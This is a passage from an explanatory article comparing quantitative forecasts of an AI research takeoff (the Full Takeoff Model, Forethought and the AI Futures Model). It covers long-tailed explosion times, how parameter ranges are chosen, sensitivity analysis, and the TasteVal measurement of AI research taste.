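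|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2029 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 2043 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 2100 or later |

AI takes longer to go from 20% to 100% of research tasks than of tasks in the economy, because it reaches 20% of research tasks more than a year earlier and reaches 100% of both at about the same time.

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives somewhat different medians, 2045 for the date and 3.6 years for the takeoff. With 10,000 draws, chance can't explain a difference that large, so the two sets of results must differ in their inputs, their code or the runs they include.

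These figures are now mostly of historical interest because compute and algorithms have both advanced faster than the model assumed. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project reported that updating the inputs moves the model's median dates to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

A lower training requirement probably also makes the takeoff shorter. Davidson's personal estimate in 2023 was that a takeoff of under a year had a probability of about 25% if the requirement was around 10^36 operations, and about 40% if it was around 10^31. If the requirement is low, the takeoff starts earlier, while companies can still increase computing power quickly by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to training. If it is much higher, they may have little room left to increase that share by the time the takeoff starts.

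### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model falls between the other two. Like Forethought's, it covers only AI research, but it begins before full automation and lets compute grow. It also separates coding from research taste (choosing good research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results), two skills that Forethought's model combines.

The first stage ends with the arrival of the automated coder (AC). The modeller extrapolates METR's time horizons and chooses the horizon at which AI could take over all of a company's coding. Together, these give the level of effective compute that AC requires. Before then, AI automates a growing share of coding tasks, which speeds up research a little, so AC arrives sooner.

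Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company runs. In Forethought's model, progress could become arbitrarily fast with enough labour, even if compute were fixed. The AI Futures Model treats labour and compute as harder to substitute for each other, so with fixed compute, even an infinite number of coders would speed up experiments only by a finite factor.

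This limit is why the second stage depends on taste. Better taste means more progress from each experiment, and the model multiplies the two:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Software then improves according to the same kind of growth equation as before. Better software raises effective compute, which makes the next AI systems better at research and so improves their taste again. The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human contribution until it reaches superintelligence (ASI) or the feedback loop weakens and further progress requires more chips.

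To see whether this loop can sustain itself, the group asks what would happen if taste were the only thing improving. Let m be the number of times that taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. Each doubling of research speed then takes b times as long as the one before, where

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

The ratio m/β corresponds to r. With Lifland's median values, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so the ratio is 0.79 and b is about 1.2, which means each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. Forethought's median r is 1.2, above the threshold. The two values aren't directly comparable, because Forethought's r includes every kind of research labour and is estimated from past efficiency gains rather than from taste.

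In Lifland's median case, then, the feedback loop fades. But in 38% of his runs the doublings get shorter through taste alone, and in 17% each takes less than 0.7 times as long as the last, which is at least as aggressive as the older model behind *AI 2027*. If the first doubling of research speed takes three months and each later one takes b times as long as the one before, ten doublings take six and a half years at b = 1.2 but less than ten months at b = 0.7.

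The full model also includes growing compute and some further gains in coding, so many runs reach ASI without a self-sustaining loop. With Lifland's inputs, the time from AC to ASI is under one year in 26% of runs and under three years in 43%, with a median of about five years. Overall, Lifland thought fast takeoffs were somewhat more likely than these results imply.

The new model predicts a slower takeoff than its predecessor, mainly because the group now estimates less improvement in taste. It gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median, about twice the probability Forethought calculates for a similar comparison. Part of the difference could come from compute, which Forethought holds fixed.

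### Medians that don't add up

Running a model once with its median inputs usually doesn't give the median forecast when several inputs are uncertain, though many readers will assume it does. The two match if only one input is uncertain and raising it always moves the result in the same direction.

Running a growth model with median inputs can give a result far from the median outcome. In a hypothetical takeoff with three independent stages, each stage has a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking twelve. The median length of each stage is one month, so a run with median inputs takes three months. But all three stages are short in only 22% of runs. In another 43%, exactly one stage is long and the takeoff lasts 14 months. The median takeoff is therefore 14 months, nearly five times as long as the run with median inputs.

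Subtracting median dates overstates the median takeoff length in the Full Takeoff Model's published results. The median date for AI that can do 20% of economic tasks is 2038.3, and the median date for 100% is 2043.3. These dates are five years apart, but the median takeoff in the same simulation is 2.9 years. Each median is computed separately, so the two dates come from different runs. The difference between the mean dates does equal the mean takeoff, which is about five years here. This mean is well above the median because takeoff lasts for decades in a minority of runs.

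A single run of the AI Futures Model at Lifland's medians can also mislead readers. It shows a loop in which taste alone can't keep progress accelerating, but the loop accelerates in 38% of the other runs. A government that planned around the median run would be planning for a fading loop, even though the model gives about a one-in-four chance of superintelligence within a year of AC.

### Inputs that move together

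The results for the invented takeoff also depend on the assumption that its stages are independent. Suppose instead that a single hidden cause, such as how quickly AI learns research skills, makes all three stages short or all three long. Each stage has the same range and the same 60% chance of being short as before, but the whole takeoff now has a 60% chance of lasting three months and a 40% chance of lasting 36 months. The median falls from 14 months to three, while the chance of a three-year takeoff rises from 6% to 40%. A simulation that drew each stage separately would get both the median and the tail wrong in this case.

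AI Futures Project therefore correlates some of its inputs, so runs in which AI quickly improves at coding also tend to have fast improvement in research taste. Some other inputs affect research both before and after AC. As a result, takeoffs that start early in the model tend to be faster. In Lifland's runs, b is below 0.7 in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder (a slightly more demanding milestone than AC) in 2027. Multiplying the probability of a 2027 arrival by 17% would underestimate the chance of an early and very fast takeoff by about half.

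Compute also links the start date of the takeoff to its length. The model assumes that compute will grow more slowly in later years, so less new hardware is added during a late takeoff. When a user noticed that changing an assumption about time horizons also changed the length of the takeoff, a member of the team tested this explanation. He delayed AC to around the start of 2040 in two separate runs, one with a less steep trend in time horizons and the other with a longer current doubling time. In both runs, getting from AC to ASI took four years and two months. The inputs that determine when the takeoff starts therefore seem to affect its length mostly by changing that date.

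Forethought faces a similar problem with r and p. It draws them independently, although r is p/β and could instead be calculated from draws of p and β, the more basic quantities. Forethought justifies this choice by noting that most of the evidence is about r, since researchers can observe how fast AI software has improved relative to the growth in research effort. Drawing r and p independently also makes β move with p, because β equals p/r. If the evidence puts r at 1.2, for example, a draw of p = 0.6 implies β = 0.5, and a draw of p = 0.15 implies β = 0.125. Drawing p and β separately could pair p = 0.6 with β = 0.125, which gives r = 4.8, well beyond the range that Forethought considers plausible.

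How inputs should be linked is also uncertain. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that early takeoffs would be faster, as his group's model implied. He suspected that a late takeoff might be extremely fast, because companies would by then have accumulated vast amounts of compute, and the first methods to reach full automation might use it so inefficiently that AI could quickly find ways to use much less. If he is right, at least one of the model's correlations has the wrong sign, and a later start would not guarantee a slower takeoff.

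## Why takeoff dates have long tails

The late end of a takeoff forecast often stretches much further than the early end, as it did in the Full Takeoff Model. Such a tail can arise because the date given by the growth equation depends on one divided by the strength of the acceleration. If that strength could be close to zero, the date could be almost arbitrarily late.

### From a range of ε to a range of dates

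Let T be the explosion time, which is the time until the growth equation reaches infinity. Let G be the proportional growth rate of software, c · A^ε, and let g be its value at the start. Each 1% gain in A raises G by about ε%, so G grows at the proportional rate εG:

dG/dt = ε · G²

The reciprocal, 1/G, is easier to follow. It is the time that software would take to improve by a factor of e (about 2.7) at the current pace. By the chain rule, it changes at the rate −(dG/dt)/G², so

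d(1/G)/dt = −ε

This means that 1/G falls by ε months every month. It starts at 1/g, and growth becomes infinite when it reaches zero. Therefore

T = 1/(εg)

If the doubling time at the starting instant is 4.5 months, g is ln 2 / 4.5, or 0.154 per month, and 1/g is 6.5 months. With ε = 0.39, T is 16.65 months, as in the worked example.

Now suppose that a forecaster knows g but considers every value of ε from 0 to 0.78 equally likely. T is later than t exactly when ε is below 1/(gt), and the chance of drawing an ε below any value x in the range is x/0.78. This gives

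P(T > t) = P(ε < 1/(gt)) = 1/(0.78 · g · t) = 8.3/t

The formula holds for t above 8.3 months, which is the date for ε = 0.78.

| ε | r, if β = 1.01 | Explosion time | Share of draws with a later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 1.77 | 8.3 months | 100% |
| 0.39 | 1.39 | 16.6 months | 50% |
| 0.20 | 1.20 | 2.7 years | 26% |
| 0.10 | 1.10 | 5.4 years | 13% |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 10.8 years | 6% |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 54 years | 1.3% |

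The median is about 17 months, and about 7% of draws (8.3/120) take more than ten years. Raising ε from 0.39 to 0.78 brings the explosion forward by only eight months, but lowering it by almost the same amount, from 0.39 to 0.01, delays it by more than 50 years.

The mean of T is infinite. With t in months, the probability density of T is 8.3/t², so the mean is the integral of t · 8.3/t² = 8.3/t. The integral up to t is 8.3 · ln(t/8.3), which grows without limit as t increases. Takeoffs of 10 to 100 years add 19 months to the mean, those of 100 to 1,000 years add another 19, and so on.

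A Monte Carlo simulation would hide this, because practically every draw gives a finite date and so the simulation always produces an average. In a typical run of 10,000 draws, that average is about seven and a half years. With a million draws it is nearly eleven, because the larger sample includes more extreme dates.

The uniform range was arbitrary, but the tail barely depends on it. Li and colleagues prove that if the probability density of ε is continuous and positive at ε = 0, then among the cases that explode, P(T > t) approaches a constant divided by t as t grows. They also try a log-normal distribution for r, matched to a 90% credible interval of 0.73 to 2.09. Among the cases with r above 1, the median is 17.3 months, 7.4% take more than ten years, and the constant is 8.7 months, compared with 8.3 months for the uniform range.

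The tail persists because researchers can't rule out values of r just above 1. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) find substantial probability that r exceeds 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, though their ranges also include values below 1. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

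### What to report

A forecaster should not report the mean of a distribution like this, because it is infinite and any simulated figure would depend on the number of draws or on where the simulation stopped. The median is much safer. Raising the lower limit for ε from 0 to 0.05 moves the median from 16.6 months to 15.6, but it cuts the 99th percentile from 69 years to 9.4 years and makes the mean finite, at 24 months. Nobody can currently measure r precisely enough to choose between the two limits, so the 99th percentile mostly reflects the forecaster's choice.

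Forecasters also need to state whether they count the cases that never explode. In the log-normal example, 26% of cases never explode because r is at or below 1, and the median of 17.3 months excludes them. Including them raises the median to about 27 months and the 75th percentile to "never". Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity by giving the probability of an explosion by a stated date, which in this example is 47% within two years, counting every case.

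A long tail is a reason to plan for both early and late dates. thezvi writes that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can dramatically change when things happen. He rejects plans that need more time than a 2027 takeoff would leave, and plans that assume 2027 with no fallback if takeoff comes later.

### Adding chance

So far each value of ε has given a single date. Li and colleagues add chance by letting software improve in separate steps at random times. The wait for each improvement follows an exponential distribution, so a month without an improvement doesn't make one more likely tomorrow. Improvements arrive at an average rate proportional to A^ε, where A is the software's current quality, and each one multiplies A by some factor above 1.

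If every improvement doubles A, ε is 0.39, and the first wait averages 4.5 months, then each average wait is 0.76 times the one before, and the average waits add up to 19 months. The doubling times in the first worked example shrink by the same factor and have the same total, so that example in effect calculated the average of a random process. In any one history, the first doubling might take two weeks or a year.

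Randomness does not change the threshold of r = 1. When r is above 1, the average waits between improvements shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, so infinitely many improvements occur in a finite time with probability 1. When r is 1 or less, the average waits never get shorter, and infinitely many improvements cannot occur in a finite time. Li and colleagues prove this for improvements of any size or mixture of sizes, provided that the sizes are positive, independent and identically distributed.

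How far chance spreads the dates depends on the size of the improvements. Li and colleagues calculate the exact distributions for ε = 0.39, with the same average pace at the start:

| Each improvement | Mean, months | 5th to 95th percentile, months | Chance of explosion within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | Practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
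| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

With 1% improvements, the total is the sum of hundreds of waits, and the short and long ones mostly cancel out. With tenfold improvements, the first wait averages 15 of the 25 months, so chance variation in that one wait can determine the date. The mean date is later for large improvements because the pace cannot rise until the first one arrives. Mixing sizes does not reduce the uncertainty, because equal improvements give the smallest relative spread of any size distribution with the same mean date and current arrival rate.

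Even so, chance adds little to the far tail. If ε is known to be 0.39 and each improvement is a doubling, the probability that the explosion takes more than ten years is about one in four billion. With tenfold improvements, it is still only about 0.07%, compared with 7% when ε was uncertain. Combining chance with uncertainty about ε leaves the constant in the 1/t tail unchanged, because a very slow explosion requires so many improvements that the random variation among them averages out.

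### Why the forecast doesn't sharpen

As the explosion gets closer, its date becomes easier to predict in calendar time, but the uncertainty relative to the time remaining stays the same if ε and the other parameters are known. After n doublings, the remaining waits form the same infinite series as at the start, with every term multiplied by 0.76^n. The distribution of the remaining time therefore shrinks by that factor without changing shape.

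At the start, the remaining time averages 19 months, with a 5th percentile of 9.7 and a 95th of 31.9. After nine doublings, it averages 1.7 months, with a 5th percentile of 0.85 and a 95th of 2.8. In both cases, the 95th percentile is 3.3 times the 5th, and the standard deviation is 37% of the mean.

When the wait between improvements is exponentially distributed, the expected remaining wait stays the same however long it has already lasted. Each day without an improvement therefore makes the expected takeoff date a day later. When an improvement arrives, the expected date moves earlier by the average length for that wait, regardless of how long it actually took.

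Li and colleagues use this to derive a practical rule for when to start preparing. Suppose a government needs twelve months to put safeguards in place and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the explosion. If each improvement is a doubling and ε is 0.39, it has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The worked example begins at 4.5 months, so a government that started on the first day would have an 86% chance of finishing in time.

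In practice, nobody would know ε. Observers would learn about it as improvements arrived, which could reduce that part of their uncertainty. Li and colleagues treat this learning as separate from the randomness of future waits. They also calculate how many improvements an observer needs to see to distinguish acceleration from steady growth.

The model is one tractable random version of the growth equation, and others are possible. It excludes setbacks, improvements that depend on each other, returns that change over time, and compute and data as separate constraints. A fixed deployment delay alone would prevent the infinity. The numbers are meant as illustrations, not as empirical forecasts of AI development.

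The size of an improvement is especially hard to estimate because it is a free parameter with no direct counterpart in the data. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. The company withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. Someone counting the manuscripts would have had to subtract those three, and still would not know how much any of the others improved AI research. The table of improvement sizes therefore shows how the spread depends on this parameter, but a forecaster can't use it to decide which row applies.

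### Ceilings and cut-off dates

Ord notes that a curve heading for infinity may turn out to be the early part of an S-curve. Li and colleagues give the example of von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who in 1960 fitted a growth curve to two thousand years of world population data and extrapolated it to reach infinity on 13 November 2026.

If the pace of improvement levels off at a ceiling, the explosion never happens, and its date has no distribution to report. Forecasters then have to ask when software will reach some finite level. From the growth equation, the time until software is M times better is

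t = (1 − M^(−ε)) / (εg)

As ε approaches zero, this time approaches ln M / g, the time that steady exponential growth would take. For a thousandfold improvement, that is 45 months. No draw of ε between 0 and 0.78 gives a longer time, so the tail that made the mean infinite is gone, provided that the ceiling is far enough above a thousandfold improvement not to slow progress before that point.

A cut-off date also makes the mean finite, but for a less informative reason. For example, a forecaster might record every explosion later than ten years as occurring at exactly ten years. The table compares the results for ε uniform between 0 and 0.78, without random waits.

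| Months until | Infinity | Infinity, entered as at most ten years | Software 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Median | 16.6 | 16.6 | 15.5 |
| 90th percentile | 83 | 83 | 35 |
| 99th percentile | 832 | 120 | 44 |
| Mean | Infinite | 31 | 19 |

The cut-off does not affect the median or the 90th percentile, but it largely determines the mean. Moving it from ten years to a hundred would raise the mean from 31 months to 50, even with no new evidence about AI. Discarding the late runs would be worse, because it would shift the percentiles too. It is better to keep them in the count and report them as "later than the cut-off", as the Full Takeoff Model's results do with "2100 or later".

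Software can improve quickly even if the explosion comes late. At ε = 0.01, the equation takes 54 years to reach infinity, but software would be more than 700 million times better after ten years if it hit no ceiling. The forecast therefore does not imply that people would have 54 years to prepare for very capable AI.

Even for a finite milestone, the long tail returns if ε can be negative. At ε = −0.39, a thousandfold improvement takes 19 years instead of 45 months, and a millionfold improvement takes about 300 years.

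## Where the parameter ranges come from and which ones matter

The length of a forecast's tail depends on whether ε can approach zero or fall below it, and so on the range modellers choose for the returns to research. They get these ranges from historical data, surveys of researchers, thought experiments and guesswork, often in combination. Forethought explains the choices behind its simulation step by step, so readers can see how much of each range is based on measurement.

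### Returns to research

Forethought's median of 1.2 for r starts from Epoch AI's empirical estimate that the efficiency of training computer vision systems doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers in the field doubled. Davidson and Houlden adjust this figure five times to fit a company whose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

| Step | Reason | r after the step |
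|---|---|---|
| Start | Measured in computer vision | 1.4 |
| × 2 | Efficient training also makes AI more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | The data omit improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning | 4 |
| × 0.75 | Compute for experiments used to grow but now stays fixed | 3 |
| × 9/16 | Growing hardware used to open up new easy gains | 1.7 |
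| − 0.5 | Returns will have worsened by 2030 | 1.2 |

The upward steps nearly triple r, and the downward steps then cut the result by 70%. The final value is close to the measured one mainly because these large corrections cancel out. For the first correction, small machine learning experiments suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Forethought uses 2. A factor of 1.7 would give a final r of 1.02, and 2.5 would give 1.5, so this choice determines whether the median case barely accelerates or clearly does. Forethought gives reasons for the factors of 1.45 and 0.75 but no calculation.

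The last step depends on another uncertain input, the ceiling on software progress. Forethought assumes that software is about 10 orders of magnitude from its limits and will cover three by 2030, which lowers r by 30%. The same step would leave r at 0.86 if the limits were 6 orders of magnitude away, and at 1.46 if they were 20 away. Runs with a more distant ceiling should therefore tend to have a higher r, but the simulation draws the ceiling and r independently, which probably makes very large explosions too rare.

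As a check, Forethought estimates r from running efficiency alone, without counting gains in capability. The estimate is 1 to 2, and Forethought concludes that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 on this narrower measure too. But the check leaves out the three downward steps in the table. If they also apply here, r falls to between 0.3 and 0.6, and the case for acceleration then depends on how much more one capable AI researcher is worth than several weaker ones.

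Forethought's final range runs from a third of the median to three times the median. For one research field in the first worked example, the data alone gave a 90% interval almost as wide, so the final range allows little extra uncertainty for errors in the five adjustments.

### The initial speed-up

No company has ever had its research labour grow 900-fold overnight, as it would with 30 copies of each researcher thinking 30 times as fast, so Forethought relies on estimates from five AI researchers who tried to imagine it. They estimated that overall progress would become 2 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5. When they estimated each source of gain separately, such as fewer bugs or more small experiments, the mean nearly tripled to 14. Forethought doubles both means, to 10 and 28, because software accounted for only half of past progress.

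The *AI 2027* team had asked researchers the opposite question, how much they would slow down with a tenth of the compute. The typical answer was 40%, from which the team inferred a speed-up of 21 times after adding further assumptions. The growth equation gives a speed-up of 15 times. At p = 0.3, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 30^0.3 = 2.8 times as fast. Making each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 30^0.5 = 5.5, a larger factor because faster thinkers don't duplicate each other's work.

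Forethought's median of 8 is below all of these estimates because it expects weaker AI systems to have already found many of the easy improvements by the time research is fully automated. That is sensible, but the size of the discount is a judgement. The range for p is also largely judgement. Forethought multiplies a λ of 0.6 by an assumed labour share of one half, and allows a factor of two either way.

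In his 2023 Full Takeoff Model, Davidson used a thought experiment to decide how much the tasks AI cannot do would hold back the rest. He imagined uploading the smartest human minds and running billions of them at 100 times normal speed. It seemed to him that they could speed up research enormously, but could not increase the supply of goods and services nearly as much without better technology. He therefore made physical bottlenecks much tighter for the economy than for research.

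### The distance to the ceiling

There is the least evidence for how far software can improve. Forethought splits the possible improvement into two parts, up to the efficiency of human learning and beyond it. For the first part, it estimates that a human's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 arithmetic operations and assumes that training the first AI to automate AI research takes 10^28. Human learning would then be four orders of magnitude more efficient, which Forethought widens to a range of two to six. For the second part, it lists ways in which learning could become more efficient than a human's.

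| Improvement on human learning | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Enough data for a brain of that size | 10 to 100,000 |
| Study time spent only on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 |
| No biological constraints on the algorithm | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

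Multiplying the low ends gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives about 14. Forethought considered 14 extremely high and suspected that some gains were counted twice, so it lowered the high end to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude from the first part gives its range of 6 to 16.

The first row was calculated by applying a scaling law for language models to the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses. Many of the other figures are guesses. In the online discussion of the paper, Davidson said he had interviewed people about possible gains beyond the brain and how big they might be, then had others review the results. He called the least transparent of these numbers particularly untrustworthy, though he thought they were still somewhat informative.

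If the guesses are sound, multiplying all the high ends exaggerates the range, because every factor would have to be at its high end at once. If the seven factors were independent and each range were a 90% interval, the product would have a 90% interval of about 6.5 to 11.4 orders of magnitude. Forethought's range of 4 to 10 is lower and slightly wider. The more serious objection, which Davidson largely accepted, is that nothing rules out much larger factors in the individual rows. The same few people made many of the guesses, so those guesses could easily all be too high or all be too low.

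Past efficiency gains don't settle how high the ceiling is. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training a system like GPT-2 rose about 100-fold in three years, and found no clear example of a much larger gain. But that figure measures how much less compute companies need to reproduce an old ability, whereas the ceiling concerns how much more ability they can get from the same compute. One reader pointed out that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors had started far behind what evolution had achieved. He estimated that computers could become about six orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than the brain before reaching ordinary physical limits.

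Davidson also reran the simulation with the top of the range raised from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude above human learning. He thought 16 was too high but that someone else could reasonably use it. The chance of three years of progress within a year barely changed, while the chance of ten years' progress rose from about 15% to about 25%. The chance of fifteen years' progress in four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%.

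### What a distribution's shape assumes

After choosing a range, the modeller has to decide how to spread probability within it and how much, if any, to put outside it. Forethought's simulation draws r from a log-uniform distribution, which has hard limits, so r can never be 3.7. The ceiling on efficiency has hard limits too, because drawing its orders of magnitude uniformly is the same as drawing efficiency itself from a log-uniform distribution.

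Draws from a lognormal distribution cluster around the median and become rarer on both sides, but no positive value is ruled out. The distribution is a natural choice for a product of many independent factors, such as the chain of corrections to r. It also treats errors as ratios, so a draw is as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it. If 0.4 and 3.6 were the ends of a lognormal 90% interval instead of hard limits, the chance that r exceeds 1 would rise only from 58% to 61%. But 5% of draws would lie above 3.6, where the most extreme explosions occur.

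The results also depend on which parameter gets the lognormal distribution. A lognormal r leaves plenty of probability just above 1, which produces the 1/t tail. A lognormal ε is always positive, so an explosion is certain, and values just above zero are very rare. Suppose ε has a median of 0.39 and a standard deviation of a factor of 3, so that about two thirds of draws lie between a third of the median and three times it, and the initial growth rate g has a median of 0.154 per month and a standard deviation of a factor of 1.5. The chance that the explosion takes more than ten years is then about 5%, close to the 7% from the uniform range in the earlier example. The chance that it takes more than 100 years is about one in 8,000, compared with one in 140 for the uniform range.

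### Changing one parameter at a time

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each uncertain input contributes to the spread of results. The simplest method is to move one input from the bottom to the top of its range while keeping the others at their medians. In Forethought's model, with every input at its median, the first year brings as much progress as 4.4 years at the recent pace.

| Input | Range | Progress at the low end | Progress at the high end |
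|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Initial speed-up, f | 2 to 32 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Distance to the ceiling | 6 to 16 years | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

By this test, r and the initial speed-up matter most, the ceiling matters somewhat and p hardly matters. But this ranking holds only near the medians. With r at 3.6, software reaches or nearly reaches the ceiling within the year, so raising the ceiling from 6 to 16 years increases the first year's progress from 6 years to about 16. With r at 0.4, the loop fades, and a higher p makes it fade faster, so raising p from 0.15 to 0.6 cuts the first year's progress from 1.4 years to 0.7.

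### Variance shares

A variance share takes account of the whole range of every input. For an outcome Y and an input X, the first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

To calculate the share of the variance in Y that X causes on its own, the modeller fixes X at one value, averages Y over all the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of X. The modeller then divides the variance of those averages by the total variance of Y.

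The explosion time T = 1/(εg) makes a convenient example. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log T = −log ε − log g

If ε and g are independent, fixing ε leaves an average that varies only with log ε. With the standard deviations used above, a factor of 3 for ε and 1.5 for g, the shares are

- ε: (ln 3)² / [(ln 3)² + (ln 1.5)²] = 1.207 / 1.371 = 88%
- g: (ln 1.5)² / [(ln 3)² + (ln 1.5)²] = 0.164 / 1.371 = 12%

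The 90% interval for T runs from 2.4 months to 9.5 years. If researchers learned that ε was exactly 0.39, the interval would shrink to between 9 and 32 months. If they learned g exactly instead, it would still run from 2.7 months to 8.5 years. Someone funding research to improve this forecast should spend most of the money on ε.

But T is equally sensitive to both inputs, since doubling either one halves it. ε accounts for more of the variance only because its value is less certain. If experiments narrowed its standard deviation to a factor of 1.5, each input would cause half the variance. An input that the modeller fixes, such as Forethought's software doubling time of three months, contributes nothing to the variance however uncertain it really is. Forethought started with a measured figure of eight or nine months, shortened it to six to include improvements made after the main training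 run, and then shortened it to three to reflect the value of greater capability.

The shares also depend on how the modeller expresses the outcome. For T itself rather than its logarithm, ε alone accounts for 80% of the variance and g alone for 6%. The remaining 14% comes from their interaction, because an error in g changes T by more months when ε is small. If ε can be arbitrarily close to zero, as in the uniform example, T has infinite variance and the shares are undefined. The modeller then has to analyse log T or the probability of an explosion by a certain date instead.

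Interactions between parameters can completely hide an important one. Raising p speeds up runs where r is above 1 and slows down runs where r is below 1. If these effects cancel on average, p has a first-order share of zero even though it changes nearly every run. A total-effect index would still detect p, because it counts an input's effects both alone and in combination with other inputs.

Correlated inputs cause a different error. If log ε and log g have a correlation of 0.5, g's share rises from 12% to 50% and ε's from 88% to 93%. The shares then add up to 143% because g's share includes variation that ε causes. This is a problem for the AI Futures Project's model, in which some inputs are deliberately correlated.

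### Results from larger models

Epoch AI's 2023 website for the Full Takeoff Model included a parameter importance analysis, but Epoch described it as a "superficial sensitivity analysis". The rankings would be of little use today because they depend on outdated parameter ranges.

In the AI Futures Model, which inputs matter depends on the outcome being forecast. The date of the automated coder (AC) is very sensitive to assumptions about time horizons, while the time from AC to superintelligence (ASI) is very sensitive to how quickly research taste improves. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one parameter, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move AC from 2028 to 2049. It calls this sensitivity excessive and offers a model with 8 parameters instead of 33. A smaller model is easier to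 understand, but removing a parameter often fixes it at an unstated value.

Estimates of less conspicuous inputs can also move the dates by years. The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor did. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) attributes much of that change to lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated.

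*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's later model of the whole economy, in which investment in AI leads to automation and the resulting growth funds more investment. Users can change many inputs, including how strongly the remaining human tasks hold back output. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that making these bottlenecks much tighter than the default usually did not prevent a large acceleration of growth. They then added three further obstacles: companies that capture only part of the value of their research, investors who think AI might never automate more than 30% of tasks, and workers who cannot move to new tasks. Even with all three, the model produced growth of more than 30% a year around full automation, and 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks.

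Potlogea and Ho give no variance shares, so their results don't show which input causes most of the spread. They do show that a model's results can be robust and still wrong, because varying its parameters reveals little about mechanisms it leaves out. GATE's recommended AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion by default, about 24% of world output. Adding the uncaptured value and the investor doubts lowers this to 15%, still far above actual spending, and Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main reason for the gap.

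### Measuring research taste

Until recently, forecasters used their judgement to set the rate at which AI's research taste improves. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured part of research taste, the skill of designing experiments and drawing conclusions from the results.

The team wrote eight AI research tasks and kept them unpublished so that models could not have seen the answers. The AI system under test decides which experiments to run, and a second AI agent, the same in every test, writes and runs the code on a single GPU. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours in total. The team also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task. They worked with the same coding agent and limits, and could not use AI to plan or interpret experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

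The test measures taste as a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 GPU hours to reach a score and the AI needs 10, the AI has a multiplier of 2. This suits the AI Futures Model, which also treats taste as a multiplier on the value of experiments. Among 20 AI models released since 2023, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months up to December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0) since then.

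To use this in a forecast, Jaffe and Sherburn compared the multipliers with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability. Since December 2025, taste has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index. Kokotajlo's August 2026 parameters imply about 8 points per doubling. Running the AI Futures Model 10,000 times with 4.6 points per doubling changed the results as follows.

| Result | Kokotajlo's parameters | With the measured rate |
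|---|---|---|
| Runs with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of ASI | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |
| Chance of ASI before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

In a taste-only singularity, doublings of research speed get shorter through taste alone. The change is large because many runs were close to the threshold. Going from 8 points to 4.6 means 1.74 times as many doublings of taste for the same gain in general ability. If the ratio m/β in Lifland's December 2025 median case rose by the same factor, it would go from 0.79 to 1.37. Each doubling of research speed would then take about 17% less time than the one before, instead of about 20% more.

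Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts. They have to assume that a trend with less than a year of data will continue, and that taste improves as quickly in real frontier research as on one GPU with fast, reliable scoring. They also assume that the parts of taste they did not measure, such as choosing which problems are worth solving, improve at the same rate.

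The rate matters more here than the level. When the team withheld the scoring method on four tasks, to make them more like real research, the multipliers of two models fell by about half. Because the two drops were proportionally similar, the experiment gave no sign that messier work would slow the trend, although four tasks are too few to be sure. Novelty is a greater concern. An AI classifier labelled 540 of the models' final submissions and found no major component that was new to the research literature. If further gains in taste require new ideas, the trend could slow. However, the best model cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts, so a bigger budget might have improved its results.

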